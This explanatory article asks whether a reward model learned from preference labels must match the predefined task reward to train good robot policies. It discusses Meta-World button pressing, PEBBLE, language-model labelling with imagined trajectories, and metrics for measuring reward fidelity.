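# Whether a learned reward model must match the true task reward to produce good robot policies

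## How robots learn from preferences, and what "true reward" means

Reinforcement learning trains a machine by trial and error. A program scores each step the machine takes with a number, called the reward, and a learning algorithm adjusts the machine's behaviour to increase the total score. Writing the scoring program is easy for a board game, because the rules determine who has won. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) gives cleaning a table and scrambling an egg as examples of jobs where it is hard. It is unclear exactly how to calculate the reward from the robot's sensor readings, and a rough version often produces a robot that scores well without doing what its designers wanted.

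In preference-based reinforcement learning, a teacher watches two short clips of behaviour and picks the better one. A neural network learns a reward function from many such choices, and the robot trains on the network's output. Christiano and colleagues nearly matched the results of ordinary reinforcement learning on eight simulated robotics tasks, using 700 comparisons per task. They also taught a simulated robot to do consecutive backflips, a task with no available reward function, using 900 comparisons and less than an hour of a person's time.

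The natural way to check a learned reward is to compare it with the reward that came with the task. This check is less reliable than it seems, because a closer match may not train a better robot.

### Pressing a button

In one simulated task, a robot arm is at a table with a button on it. The task comes from *Meta-World*, a collection of 50 table-top tasks for a single arm. Yu, Quillen and colleagues (2019) built the collection so that researchers could compare learning algorithms on the same tasks. *METTA* (2026) describes it as a popular benchmark for meta-reinforcement learning, the study of agents that adapt quickly to new tasks.

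The state is a list of 39 numbers that the simulator supplies at every step, including the position of the gripper, how far it is open and where the button is. The robot responds with an action, which consists of a small movement of the gripper in three dimensions and a force for its fingers. The policy is the rule that turns states into actions, usually written π(a | s), the probability of taking action a in state s. One attempt at the task runs for up to 500 steps in the experiments of Yu and colleagues. The sequence of states and actions in an attempt is a trajectory, and a segment is a short stretch of a trajectory.

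Add up the rewards along a trajectory and the result is its return. Later rewards usually count for less:

return = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

Here γ, the discount factor, is slightly below 1. At the value of 0.99 that Yu and colleagues used, a reward 100 steps away counts for about 37% as much as the same reward now. Reinforcement learning searches for the policy with the highest expected return. This is its only measure of performance, so the policy it learns depends on where the rewards come from.

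### The goal and the two rewards

When the task is to press a button, the goal is for the button to be down at the end, and a yes-or-no success criterion checks whether it is. Yu and colleagues gave each task such a criterion because, they write, reward values are "not directly indicative" of how successful a policy is. In most tasks, the object must end up within a small distance of its target, such as 5 cm.

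If the robot is trained on the success criterion alone, with a reward of 1 for success and 0 otherwise, an untrained arm moves about and hardly ever hits the button, and a long run of zeros gives the algorithm nothing to improve on. Benchmark designers therefore also supply a predefined reward, which gives credit for progress at each step. In Meta-World, this reward combines parts for reaching, grasping and placing, or only some of these in simpler tasks, on a scale from 0 to 10, where 10 means that the robot has solved the task. Meta-World's designers wanted the algorithms of the day to be able to learn each task, and they wanted the rewards to be similar across tasks. Both aims were about helping algorithms learn, not about specifying exactly how much better one attempt at pressing a button is than another.

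The learned reward is the network that a researcher fits to preference labels, the teacher's judgements of which of two segments is better.

Many papers call the predefined reward the "true" reward. *B-Pref* (Lee, Smith and colleagues, 2021), a benchmark for preference-based methods, uses the term "ground truth reward". *Online Preference-based Reinforcement Learning with Self-augmented Feedback from Large Language Model* (Tu, Sun and colleagues, 2025) uses "privileged predefined reward", which is clumsier but more accurate. Calling the reward "true" is misleading because it can change while the task stays the same, as happened in Meta-World. *Meta-World+* (McLean, Chatzaroulas and colleagues, 2025) reports that at some point a new set of hand-written rewards overwrote the original set. For picking up an object and placing it, the old function peaked at around 1,200 and the new one at 10.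 A researcher who compared a learned reward with the "true" reward before and after the switch would have been using two different functions for the same task.

The choice between the two sets of rewards also affected the robots' performance. When McLean and colleagues trained a single policy on ten tasks at once, one algorithm succeeded in 26.2% of attempts with the old rewards and 73.6% with the new, and the other algorithms they tested this way also improved. A meta-learning algorithm called MAML did about equally well with either set, so the effect depends on the learner. *Benchmarking Massively Parallelized Multi-Task Reinforcement Learning for Robotics Tasks* (2025) used a different robot arm and retuned the reward for every task so that each was solvable.

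*Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning* (Tien, He and colleagues, 2022) shows how much the three measures can disagree. In one experiment, a simulated robot had to feed a patient with a spoon. The researchers trained one policy on a learned reward and another on the predefined reward, then scored both by learned reward, predefined reward and success rate. The policy trained on the learned reward scored higher on that reward (277 against 124) but much lower on the predefined reward (−27 against 129), and it succeeded in 60% of attempts, compared with 99% for the other policy.

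### From comparisons to a reward function

A label contains no number, only a choice, so fitting a reward to labels requires some assumption about how rewards lead to choices. The usual one is the Bradley-Terry model, which Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952 as a way of estimating scores from paired comparisons. Write R(A) for the sum of the learned reward over the steps of segment A. The model then puts the probability that a teacher prefers A to B at

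P(A over B) = exp R(A) / (exp R(A) + exp R(B)).

Suppose the learned rewards add up to 3.0 over segment A and 2.0 over segment B. Since e³ is about 20.1 and e² is about 7.4, the probability that the teacher prefers A is 20.1 / 27.5, or 73%. This probability depends only on the difference between the sums. Christiano and colleagues compared this to Elo ratings in chess, where the difference between two players' ratings predicts how often one beats the other.

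Training adjusts the network until its predictions fit the labels. The measure of misfit is the cross-entropy loss, which for one pair is

loss = −[ y log P(A over B) + (1 − y) log P(B over A) ],

with y = 1 if the teacher chose A, 0 if the teacher chose B, and 0.5 for a tie. In the example, a label for A costs 0.31 and a label for B costs 1.31. The unexpected label also pulls on the difference between the two sums nearly three times as hard as the expected one. Summed over thousands of pairs, these pulls raise the reward of whatever the better segments have in common.

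The model describes people only roughly, and *On The Fragility of Learned Reward Functions* (2023) calls it widely used but approximate. It implies that a teacher almost never errs when the difference in reward is large, with a predicted error rate under 1% at a difference of 5. Real people sometimes click the wrong button however large the difference is, so Christiano and colleagues added a 10% chance that the answer is random.

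Even with perfect teachers, a set of labels would fit many reward functions equally well. If both segments in the example are ten steps long, adding 0.5 to the learned reward at every step changes the sums to 8.0 and 7.0. The difference is still 1.0, and the prediction is still 73%, because the same factor, e⁵, multiplies every term of the fraction and cancels. No number of comparisons between equal-length segments can therefore distinguish the two functions. Christiano and colleagues noted that the data do not determine the position of the rewards, and they rescaled the network's output to an average of zero. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (2022) examines more generally what such data leave undetermined.

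### The online loop

A reward network needs labels from comparisons of a robot's clips before it can teach the robot, but an untrained robot produces no clips worth comparing. Most methods solve this problem by training the robot and the reward network together. *PEBBLE* (2021) introduced the version that much of the later robotics work builds on.

A person can learn very little from two clips of an arm twitching at random, so the algorithm first trains the policy to explore, without human feedback. It rewards the robot for reaching states unlike those it has visited before, using a bonus that grows with the distance from the current state to its near neighbours among past states. A replay buffer stores each step the robot takes as a state, the action that followed, the reward and the next state.

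The algorithm then draws pairs of segments from the buffer, each segment ten steps long in the Meta-World experiments, and the teacher picks the better one in each pair. The algorithm can draw pairs at random or select those on which the current reward model is uncertain. One sign of uncertainty is disagreement within an ensemble, a group of reward networks (three, in this case) trained on the same labels. The algorithm adds the new labels to the old ones and trains the networks on the whole set with the cross-entropy loss.

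After the reward model changes, every step stored in the buffer still has a score from an earlier model. A policy that learned from this mixture would be optimizing several rewards at once, so the algorithm recomputes every stored reward with the latest model. Christiano and colleagues had dealt with changing rewards by using methods that learn only from fresh experience, which avoids outdated scores but requires far more experience.

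Finally, soft actor-critic (SAC) improves the policy. SAC trains two kinds of network: a critic, which estimates the return that will follow an action in a given state, and an actor, which is the policy and shifts towards actions with high estimated returns. A bonus for variety keeps the actor from settling too early on one way of moving. Because SAC can learn from old experience, it can keep using the relabelled buffer. The better policy then produces new segments, the teacher compares some of them, and the cycle repeats until the budget of questions runs out.

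Collecting comparisons throughout training matters because the policy keeps reaching states that no earlier clip contained. When Christiano and colleagues collected all their comparisons at the start, one agent learned to avoid losing points in the video game Pong but not to score them, so its rallies went on indefinitely.

### The scripted teacher

In most published experiments on this loop, a scripted teacher answers the questions instead of a person. It adds up the predefined reward over each segment and prefers the segment with the larger sum.

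Researchers have practical reasons to let a program, rather than a person, make the comparisons. Christiano and colleagues' contractors took three to five seconds per comparison, which adds up to hours for each training run, and a fair comparison of algorithms needs many runs. A program answers immediately and consistently. Its predefined reward also gives researchers a standard to measure against, since nobody has access to the reward function in a person's head. Lee and colleagues could score each method by dividing its return by that of a policy trained directly on the predefined reward. For the robot-arm tasks in the same benchmark, such as button-pressing, they reported success rates instead.

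A scripted teacher also has much more information than a person. Tu and colleagues describe two failed attempts at the button task. In one, the arm drifts far upwards, and in the other it moves a little to the left and back. A person could prefer either, based on smoothness or distance to the button, but the scripted teacher picks the one with the higher summed reward. To study more human-like answers, Lee and colleagues wrote scripted teachers that sometimes flip a label, give more weight to the end of a clip, declare ties or decline to answer. The learning algorithms coped with the ties and refusals but often did badly when labels were wrong.

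Even when the script makes no errors, its labels don't record the margin of a win, so wins by 0.1 and by 50 are labeled the same. The scale of the learned reward therefore depends partly on accidents of training. As long as the network orders the pairs correctly, doubling all its outputs lowers the loss further. In the earlier example, doubling gives 6.0 and 4.0, and the prediction becomes 88%.

With such a teacher, the learned reward is an indirect copy of the predefined one. *PEBBLE* therefore treats the performance of SAC trained on the predefined reward as an upper bound, though this bound does not always hold. Christiano and colleagues found that robots trained with 1,400 scripted labels did slightly better on the predefined reward than robots trained on it directly. Tu and colleagues used labels from a language model with no access to the predefined reward, and they report success rates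 on Meta-World that match or exceed those under the scripted teacher.

Whether a learned reward has to be "right" is therefore two questions: whether it must agree with the predefined reward, which somebody wrote to make a task learnable, and whether it must agree with the goal. The answer to the second is not obviously yes, because a robot rewarded for moving its gripper to a point just below a button's surface will press the button, even though the reward has no term for the button.

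## A less faithful reward that trained a better policy

The clearest case of a learned reward that matched the predefined reward less well but trained a more successful robot comes from Tu and colleagues. They found it while trying to replace the scripted teacher, because needing a predefined reward to produce labels defeats the purpose of learning a reward. Their method, RL-SaLLM-F (reinforcement learning from self-augmented LLM feedback), uses a language model as the teacher instead.

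### Judging one failure against another

The language model, GPT-4o-mini, is a small, cheap model that OpenAI released in July 2024. It receives only text. For each step of a segment, a program lists the position of the gripper, how far the gripper is open, and the positions of the object and the target. The model reads a task description and the lists for two segments, writes out its reasoning, and picks the better segment.

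Tu and colleagues first tried this with no other change to PEBBLE. On Meta-World's Button Press task, the language model's labels agreed with the scripted teacher's 58.2% of the time, compared with about 50% expected by chance, and the robot performed badly throughout training. They call the cause query ambiguity. Early in training, both segments in a pair tend to be failures, and the instruction to press the button isn't enough to determine which failure is better. When the language model's labels for such pairs are guesses, the reward network fits noise. The noisy reward keeps the policy poor, and the poor policy produces more pairs of failures.

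Their first remedy was to ask the model every question twice, swapping the order of the segments the second time. The algorithm discards the pair if the model's choice changes, as it would if the model always picked whichever segment came first. This removed between 34% and 38% of pairs on the four tasks for which Tu and colleagues give figures. When they kept the inconsistent pairs as ties instead, the reward network learned less efficiently. Double-checking raised agreement on Button Press to 64.8%, presumably in part because it dropped the closest calls. The policy improved but still did not learn to press the button.

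Ambiguous queries have remained a problem since GPT-4o-mini. *SPEAR* (Wu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) reports that vision-language models, which compare images instead of coordinates, frequently abstain when a comparison is visually hard. Its algorithm asks only about pairs the model can probably tell apart. It starts the robot on guidance generated by the model, then uses preferences to refine the reward. The algorithm reached an average success rate of 88.9% on manipulation benchmarks, 23.3 percentage points above the methods it was compared with.

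### Imagined trajectories

As its second remedy, RL-SaLLM-F gives the language model the better segment of a pair, and the model writes a new segment that starts from the same state and does the task better. A program checks the new segment's length and format, converts the text back into states, and adds the two segments to the training data as a pair, with the new one labeled as preferred.

The procedure does not check whether a robot could perform the imagined movement. Tu and colleagues argue that this doesn't matter, because the robot never copies the movement. Only the reward network learns from it, and in their set-up the reward at each step depends on the current state alone. A segment in which the gripper leaps across the table to the button in ten steps can therefore still teach the network to give more reward to states near the button than to states far from it.

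With imagined pairs in the training data, the robot learned Button Press, and the model's average agreement with the scripted teacher rose to 72.3%. Agreement rose because the robot's own segments became easier to judge. A better policy produces more varied behaviour, including successes, and a success beside a failure is easy to judge. The imagined trajectories did not change how the model labels these segments, and Tu and colleagues had not improved its judgement with better prompts. Agreement with the scripted teacher is therefore partly a result of a good policy, which makes it hard to say how much agreement helped to produce one.

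### Eight tasks

For the main experiment, Tu and colleagues chose eight Meta-World tasks in which a robot had to press a button, open a drawer, close a drawer, open a door, unlock a door, open a window, pull up a handle or reach a point. To succeed, the robot had to achieve the goal within the step limit and maintain it until the attempt ended, so a button that sprang back did not count. Each training run lasted 500,000 steps and allowed up to 2,000 queries about ten-step segments, made in batches of 20. They repeated every run with five random seeds.

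They compared RL-SaLLM-F with two methods that use the predefined reward. PEBBLE uses it indirectly, through the scripted teacher's labels. It had the same query budget, segment length and reward network as RL-SaLLM-F. SAC trains on the predefined reward directly and again serves as the upper bound.

RL-SaLLM-F did about as well as PEBBLE overall. It did better than PEBBLE on Button Press and Drawer Open, where it also performed about as well as SAC, but it learned more slowly than PEBBLE on some of the other tasks. Tu and colleagues present the comparison as a reference only, since the other two methods use information that theirs lacks. Five seeds also leave considerable room for chance, and the evidence that RL-SaLLM-F is better than PEBBLE is limited to the learning curves on those two tasks.

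The result is still striking because the labels were so poor. If the budget of 2,000 counts pairs before any discards, about 1,270 of the robot's own pairs survived on Button Press, and the model labelled about 350 of those (28%) differently from the scripted teacher. PEBBLE had all 2,000 pairs, with no disagreements. Simulated labelling errors hurt performance at much lower rates. *Residual Reward Models* (2025), which tests a method for combining a learned reward with a hand-written or machine-written one, reports worse performance once 15% of a scripted teacher's labels are wrong.

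One explanation is that the disagreements in RL-SaLLM-F are less serious than simulated errors, which can flip any label, including one that ranks a clear success above a clear failure. Tu and colleagues suggest that the scripted teacher is biased, because it labels one segment as better however small the difference in summed reward, and a person or a language model may reasonably rank two nearly equal segments the other way. If most disagreements concern such pairs, they do the reward network little harm. The language model's own mistakes must account for some disagreements too, because a larger model agreed with the scripted teacher more often.

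*Learning in Context, Guided by Choice* (2026) used a much simpler labelling problem that left no room for a difference of opinion. Language models compared paths through a small grid by how often each path visited a goal square. Several open models from the Qwen2.5 family did badly because they miscounted. GPT-4.1, a larger OpenAI model that could write and run short Python code to count the visits, matched the underlying reward on all 100 pairs. Two failed attempts to press a button can't be compared by such a count unless somebody has already written the predefined reward.

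### What the reward traces show

To see what the networks had learned, Tu and colleagues plotted the reward each network gave at every step of two Button Press trajectories, rescaled so the curves were comparable. In the expert trajectory, the arm goes straight to the button, presses it and stays still. In the suboptimal one, it wanders for a while, presses the button and then slides off the centre, so the button springs back.

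PEBBLE's reward closely followed the predefined reward on both tasks, as expected of an indirect copy. RL-SaLLM-F's reward departed further from the predefined reward, but RL-SaLLM-F had the higher success rate.

Tu and colleagues briefly offer two guesses about why this happened, but they tested neither. One is "the predefined reward being less effective than the goal-based evaluation reward", which would mean that PEBBLE accurately learned a reward that was poorly suited to training the policy. The other is that imagined trajectories made reward network training more stable, which led to better policy improvement.

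The observation is weakly supported because it rests on two trajectories of a single task, both chosen to illustrate a point. A reward network can match the predefined reward on those two trajectories and still differ greatly from it in the thousands of states the robot visits while learning the task. The size of the discrepancy is also not quantified.

Their own experiments count against a simple version of the first guess. If the predefined reward for Button Press were a poor guide to pressing buttons, SAC ought to suffer from it most, because SAC trains on that reward at every step. SAC did about as well as RL-SaLLM-F. Whatever held PEBBLE back on this task seems to have entered between the predefined reward and the copy of it. (Other tasks have predefined rewards that are weaker measures of the goal, and the guess may do better there.)

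The stability guess also has a problem. When Tu and colleagues trained the reward network on imagined pairs alone, the robot improved quickly at first and then often became unstable. Imagined trajectories may steady the training when combined with labelled pairs of real segments, but they don't do so by themselves. Other experiments would have to test directly whether a steadier reward network trains better policies.

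### Fidelity within the method

Tu and colleagues removed the parts of RL-SaLLM-F one at a time on four tasks. The table gives the percentage of the model's labels that agreed with the scripted teacher's, averaged over five seeds. The last row gives the percentage of pairs that double-checking discarded.

| Version | Button Press | Door Open | Door Unlock | Handle Pull |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full RL-SaLLM-F | 72.3 | 65.2 | 71.7 | 67.7 |
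| Without double-checking | 63.1 | 60.1 | 66.3 | 61.1 |
| Imagined pairs only | 62.8 | 59.6 | 59.6 | 57.7 |
| Without imagined pairs | 64.8 | 60.6 | 66.3 | 65.9 |
| Discarded by the full method | 36.7 | 37.9 | 34.1 | 37.4 |

(In the version with imagined pairs only, the model still labelled the robot's segments so that its agreement could be measured, but the reward network did not train on those labels.)

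Every reduced version agreed less with the scripted teacher than the full method did, and trained less successful robots. The version without imagined pairs did worst by a clear margin. On the suboptimal trajectory, the network trained only on imagined pairs gave a sudden peak of reward at step 146 that the predefined reward lacks, and the network trained without them wrongly kept the reward high from step 130 to step 145. The full method stayed closer to the predefined reward than either.

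On Drawer Open, Tu and colleagues replaced GPT-4o-mini with GPT-4o, a larger and better model that cost about 20 times as much per token. Label agreement rose, the imagined trajectories earned more predefined reward, and the robot succeeded more often. GPT-4o also labeled more pairs as equal instead of choosing between them.

Among the versions of RL-SaLLM-F, those with more faithful rewards succeeded more often. None of these experiments isolates fidelity, though. Using GPT-4o improved both the labels and the imagined trajectories, and a more successful robot produces segments that are easier to label, as the Button Press figures showed. The ablations do rule out the idea that RL-SaLLM-F worked *because* its reward was unfaithful, since the versions with less faithful rewards did worse.

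### Information that the scripted teacher cannot pass on

The exception, in which a less faithful reward trained a better policy, appears only in the comparison with PEBBLE. Those two methods also differ in another way, since RL-SaLLM-F uses imagined trajectories and PEBBLE has no equivalent.

The scripted teacher can score every state exactly, but it gives feedback only by choosing between segments of behavior the robot has already produced. If the arm never touches the button in the first 50,000 steps, every label compares two segments far from the button, and the network has to extrapolate the reward for states at the button. An imagined segment can end at the button. Adding it to the data as the preferred segment in a pair raises the learned reward there before the arm has reached it, which gives the policy a target to move towards. The imagined segment is somewhat like a demonstration,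 but it provides only the destination and not the movements needed to get there.

The imagined segments scored well even under the predefined reward. Tu and colleagues found that these segments earned more on average than the real segments the language model had preferred, and about as much as, or more than, those the scripted teacher preferred. The quality of the imagined segments also correlated with the robot's success across tasks. It was highest relative to PEBBLE's preferred segments on Button Press and Drawer Open, the two tasks where RL-SaLLM-F did better. This correlation covers only a handful of tasks, but it fits an explanation based on extra information better than either of the guesses in the remark. The results also mean that the language model's judgments of segment quality largely matched the predefined reward.

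If RL-SaLLM-F's advantage came from extra information, that advantage should shrink when the scripted teacher can answer many more questions. A re-run of the method supports this, though it changed too much at once to prove it. In *PRIMT*, Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2025) ran the RL-SaLLM-F code on eight tasks from three benchmarks, including Button Press and Door Open. They used GPT-4o, a prompt that also asks the model to verify its answer, segments of 100 steps and up to 20,000 labels. The scripted teacher had the same number of labels, ten times as many as in the original experiment, and RL-SaLLM-F performed worse than it did. On the three Meta-World tasks, the reported differences imply that RL-SaLLM-F reached roughly three-quarters of the scripted teacher's final performance.

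The re-run shows that the original result depends on its conditions, since it did not hold even with a stronger language model. This is not a straightforward failure to replicate, though, because a list of coordinates for 100 steps is harder to read than one for ten, and much harder to write well.

Wang and colleagues also dispute RL-SaLLM-F's rule that an imagined trajectory is always labeled as better than the real one. RL-SaLLM-F struggled early in training on ManiSkill, a benchmark where states and actions have many more dimensions. They attribute this to imagined trajectories that were labeled as better than the real ones but weren't. In their method, PRIMT, the language model writes short programs, which are run in the simulator to produce 200 physically possible trajectories before training begins. In some, the robot presses the button, and in others it approaches the button but misses.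 PRIMT then labels these trajectories like any other segment, without assuming they are better.

PRIMT matched the scripted teacher on most tasks and beat it on two, sweeping an object into a hole and inserting a peg. It is the second method without access to the predefined reward to outdo a teacher with full access, though it also had trajectories that the scripted teacher's robot lacked. When Wang and colleagues left out these initial trajectories, the robot learned more slowly at first but ended up at a similar level. With 20,000 labels, the initial trajectories mattered less than the imagined pairs had in the experiment with 2,000. SAC trained on the predefined reward did best on all eight tasks, so the predefined reward is again probably not the reason the scripted teacher's robots failed to learn some behaviors.

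A direct test would give PEBBLE the imagined trajectories along with its usual scripted labels. If PEBBLE then outperformed RL-SaLLM-F on Button Press, the less faithful reward would have won only because it came with better data. Neither Tu and colleagues nor Wang and colleagues report this experiment. The closest one is in *Residual Reward Models*, where the teacher is scripted throughout and the robot's reward is the sum of a prior reward, which can come from a language model, and a correction learned from the labels. With a language model's prior, the robot still succeeded at least 85% of the time after the number of labels was cut, in one case from the usual 5,000 to 500, and the combined rewards were less affected by the cuts than standard preference learning. The scripted labels were the same kind that PEBBLE uses, so the improvement came from the information added to them.

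## How fidelity is measured on robot trajectories, and whether it predicts the policy

Tu and colleagues judged fidelity by eye, from the curves of learned rewards over two attempts at one task. Other researchers quantify it, but they use many different metrics, which can rank the same two rewards in opposite orders. Whether a faithful reward trains a better robot depends partly on the fidelity metric.

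### Comparing rewards step by step

A reward trace, the kind of curve Tu and colleagues drew, shows when a reward goes wrong, but only on the trajectory someone chose to plot. In *Position*, Tian, Wu and Bajcsy (2026) recorded a robot trying to lift a lid with two hands and put it on a table without hitting a bowl. The lid hit the bowl, and the rewards from three learned models kept rising through the collision.

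To summarise many steps at once, researchers often use the Pearson correlation between the learned reward r̂ and a reference r:

ρ = Σ (r̂ₜ − mean r̂)(rₜ − mean r) / √( Σ (r̂ₜ − mean r̂)² × Σ (rₜ − mean r)² )

The correlation runs from −1 to 1 and reaches 1 when plotting one series against the other gives a rising straight line. Adding a constant to the learned reward, or multiplying it by a positive number, leaves the correlation unchanged. This suits rewards learned from preferences, whose offset and scale are largely arbitrary.

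The mean absolute error (MAE) keeps the scale. It is the average size of the gap between prediction and reference:

MAE = (1/N) Σ |r̂ᵢ − rᵢ|

*RoboReward* (Lee, Wagenmaker and colleagues, 2026) uses mean absolute error (MAE) to evaluate a reward model that grades a video of a whole attempt from 1 to 5. An MAE below 1 means that the model's grades differ from the correct ones by less than one point on average.

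Pearson correlation and mean absolute error can rank two learned rewards in opposite orders. Suppose a robot carries a cup towards a shelf, drops it and never picks it up again, so that its progress at six evenly spaced moments is 0, 0.3, 0.6, 0.9, 0.3 and 0.3. One learned reward rises steadily with time, from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.2, whatever the robot does. A second is always one hundredth of the true progress. The second has the higher correlation with progress, at 1.00 against 0.31, but the first has the lower mean absolute error, at 0.30 against 0.40.

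Neither verdict is right for every use. The reward's tiny size does no harm if the learning algorithm trains on that reward alone and rescales it first, but the reward may have almost no effect if the algorithm adds it to another one.

### Comparing rankings

Pairwise accuracy tests whether the learned reward ranks trajectories correctly, rather than comparing reward values. It is the share of pairs in which the learned reward gives the better trajectory the higher total, so guessing scores 50%. It is the natural test for a reward trained on preference labels, but it ignores how far apart the two totals are and at which steps the reward was earned. The score also depends heavily on which pairs are chosen, as GPT-4o-mini's trouble with pairs of failed trajectories showed.

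Kendall's tau extends the idea to a longer ranking. It takes every possible pair of items, subtracts the number in the wrong order from the number in the right order, and divides by the number of pairs:

τ = (right − wrong) / all pairs

With no ties, tau is twice the pairwise accuracy minus 1, so an accuracy of 85% corresponds to a tau of 0.70.

The ranking can compare single attempts or whole policies. To rank policies, a researcher runs each one many times and averages the learned return. Errors that vary at random between attempts largely cancel out, so a noisy reward may rank policies much better than it ranks attempts. Averaging doesn't remove consistent errors, so a reward that always gives too high a score to smooth movement will also give too high a score to a smooth policy, however many attempts are averaged.

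### A score that rises with time

A physical robot usually has no predefined reward to compare a learned reward with, so researchers have used the order of video frames as a substitute. Later frames of a successful demonstration generally show more progress than earlier ones. Value-order correlation (VOC) is the correlation between a model's scores and the order of the frames, averaged over successful videos.

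A low VOC is a bad sign, because a model that scores the frames of successful videos in a jumbled order doesn't recognise ordinary progress, but a high VOC is only weak evidence that a model does, since any score that rises with time will have one. *Robotic Reward Models in the Foundation-Model Era* (Liang, Lin and colleagues, 2026) demonstrated this with a control that ignores the video and reports the fraction of time elapsed. The control had a VOC of 1.000, higher than that of every learned model tested. The reward that rose while the cup lay on the floor would also have a perfect VOC.

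Tian and colleagues make a related objection. If a robot moves an object steadily to its destination but topples a bowl on the way, the trajectory still shows plenty of progress over time, and the accident cannot be detected from the order of the frames.

### Reward functions and the behaviour they produce

All these measures compare the outputs of two reward functions, which is more useful than comparing their parameters. Suppose two rewards are weighted sums of closeness to the button and smoothness of movement. The weights (1, 2) and (10, 20) look far apart, but the same policy maximises both rewards because the second is ten times the first. Parameters are even less informative in neural networks, because networks with quite different weights can compute the same function. Some distance measures, such as EPIC, remove certain harmless differences before comparing two reward functions,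 but they need a predefined reward as the reference.

The alternative is to compare behaviour, usually by training a policy on each reward and seeing which robot does better. Wang, Ou and colleagues objected in *Reward Model Evaluation via Automatically-Ranked Policy Alignment* (2026) that this mixes up the quality of the reward with the quality of the training. A good reward can look bad because training was unstable or used the wrong settings. Each test also requires a full training run.

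Their own measure, the policy preference alignment coefficient (PPAC), checks whether a candidate reward puts a series of policies in the right order. To build the series, they start from a set of comparisons, each containing a preferred and a rejected trajectory. They train a weak policy π to imitate the rejected trajectories. From the preferred ones, they estimate Q(s, a), the return that follows if the robot takes action a in state s and an expert then takes over. They move the weak policy towards the expert in small steps:

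new π(a | s) ∝ π(a | s) × exp( (Q(s, a) − V(s)) / α )

V(s) is the average of Q over the current policy's actions, and α controls the size of the step. The step makes actions more likely if their Q is above this average. Repeating it gives a sequence of policies that should run from worst to best. The candidate reward is then used to score sample trajectories from every policy, and the scores put the policies in order. PPAC is the Spearman rank correlation between this order and the original sequence, averaged over the starting states in the data. It is 1 when the two orders match and −1 when one is the reverse of the other.

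Wang and colleagues report that PPAC was a better measure of reward quality than existing ones in tests on grid worlds and a continuous control task. But its assumptions fit the online loop poorly, because it treats every preferred trajectory as expert behavior, while early in training the preferred trajectory is often just the better of two failures.

The ladder is also open to doubt. Wang and colleagues state that every exact step improves the policy, but Q measures the value of a first action when an expert takes over afterwards. A clumsy policy can get worse if it tries an expert's risky opening move more often without the skill to complete it. Even a correct ladder contains only policies between the rejected behaviour and the expert's, and a policy trained on a faulty reward may fall outside that range.

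### How faithful learned robot rewards are

Early methods such as *RL-VLM-F* (2024) trained a separate reward for each task, using a vision-language model's choices between images. Newer methods use a single reward model that takes a video and a written instruction, and scores the video on whatever task the instruction describes.

Liang and colleagues built a benchmark for such models, RRM-Bench-1K, from 1,117 videos of real robots performing 52 tasks using learned policies. They listed the conditions that each task's instruction requires. Annotators marked every moment when the robot met or undid one of these conditions, and a program converted the marks into a progress score that drops when the robot undoes its own work. This reference score is much closer to the task's goal than a predefined reward is, because nobody designed it to help a robot learn.

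They tested 27 evaluators. Nineteen were specialised reward models, and the rest were mainly general-purpose models in the GPT, Claude and Gemini families. The best were good at judging whole attempts. When attempts at a task differed in how much the robot had completed, three of the evaluators gave the most complete attempt the highest final score at least three-quarters of the time. A random pick would be right less than half the time.

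The evaluators were far worse at assigning credit step by step. Liang and colleagues sampled the videos once per second and checked whether each evaluator's score rose and fell when the reference did. No evaluator was right more than 86.5% of the time, whereas a program that always answers "rising" would be right about 90% of the time, because most changes in the reference are rises.

Scoring only the falls is a fairer test. Precision is the share of predicted falls that really happened, recall is the share of real falls that the model predicted, and F1 combines them as 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall). Given the whole series of frames, GPT-6.1 Sol had a precision of 0.74, a recall of 0.24 and an F1 of 0.37. Given only two frames at a time, its recall rose to 0.36, but it raised many more false alarms and its precision dropped to 0.33.

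The table shows that the common measures are only weakly related to this ability. Kendall's tau is computed here on attempts at the same task, ranked by their final scores.

| Evaluator | VOC | Kendall's tau | F1 for falls |
|---|---|---|---|
| Elapsed time only | 1.000 | 0 | 0 |
| RoboReward-4B | 0.807 | 0.314 | 0.072 |
| Robometer-4B | 0.832 | 0.473 | 0.214 |
| VLAC-Cut-30B | 0.695 | 0.261 | 0.272 |
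| Flora-Rewarder-27B | 0.915 | 0.572 | 0.252 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.929 | 0.646 | 0.354 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 0.898 | 0.695 | 0.366 |

RoboReward-4B has a high VOC but the lowest score for falls, partly because its five grades are too coarse to register most changes. VLAC-Cut was the best of the specialised models at detecting falls from a single camera. However, when an attempt failed because the robot made the right movements without the required effect, or broke a condition of the instruction, VLAC-Cut gave it a final score typical of a success at least half the time.

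The general-purpose models' accuracy also depended on the kind of setback. They detected many of the losses of progress that followed a dropped object, but did little better than chance when the robot put an object in the wrong place. Unlike a drop, a wrong placement looks like a success to anyone who doesn't check it against the instruction.

In one video, a robot putting books back knocked the whole shelf over after about 20 seconds. Liang and colleagues plotted nine models' scores over time for this video. Five models' scores dropped when the shelf fell, and two models' scores ended higher than before.

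Nearly two-thirds of the evaluators gave scores that correlated better with elapsed time than with the state of the task on most videos of attempts in which progress reversed or stopped short of completion. This is unsurprising, because many reward models are trained on successful demonstrations in which frame t of T is labelled t/T, so they learn that progress increases with time. Some developers add videos played backwards to teach the model about setbacks, but a model can learn to recognize reversed video without learning to recognize a setback that happens in forward time, such as a dropped cup.

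In *ROBOMETER*, Liang, Korkmaz and colleagues (2026) added comparisons between trajectories to counter the weakness of time labels. They trained a model on over a million trajectories from 21 kinds of robot, including many failures. The model learned to predict time-based progress on expert demonstrations, recognise success, and choose the better of two trajectories. The comparisons let it learn from failed attempts whose step-by-step progress nobody could label. On existing benchmarks and trajectories from six unfamiliar scenes, Robometer improved on earlier models by an average of 14% in rank correlation. It was also 32% better, in relative terms, at telling successful trajectories from suboptimal ones.

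The separate measurements in RRM-Bench-1K fit this account. Robometer had the second-highest tau of the specialised models tested with one camera, as expected of a model trained on comparisons of whole trajectories. It was unremarkable at detecting drops in task progress in general, but it detected more than half of the cases where the robot achieved something and then lost it.

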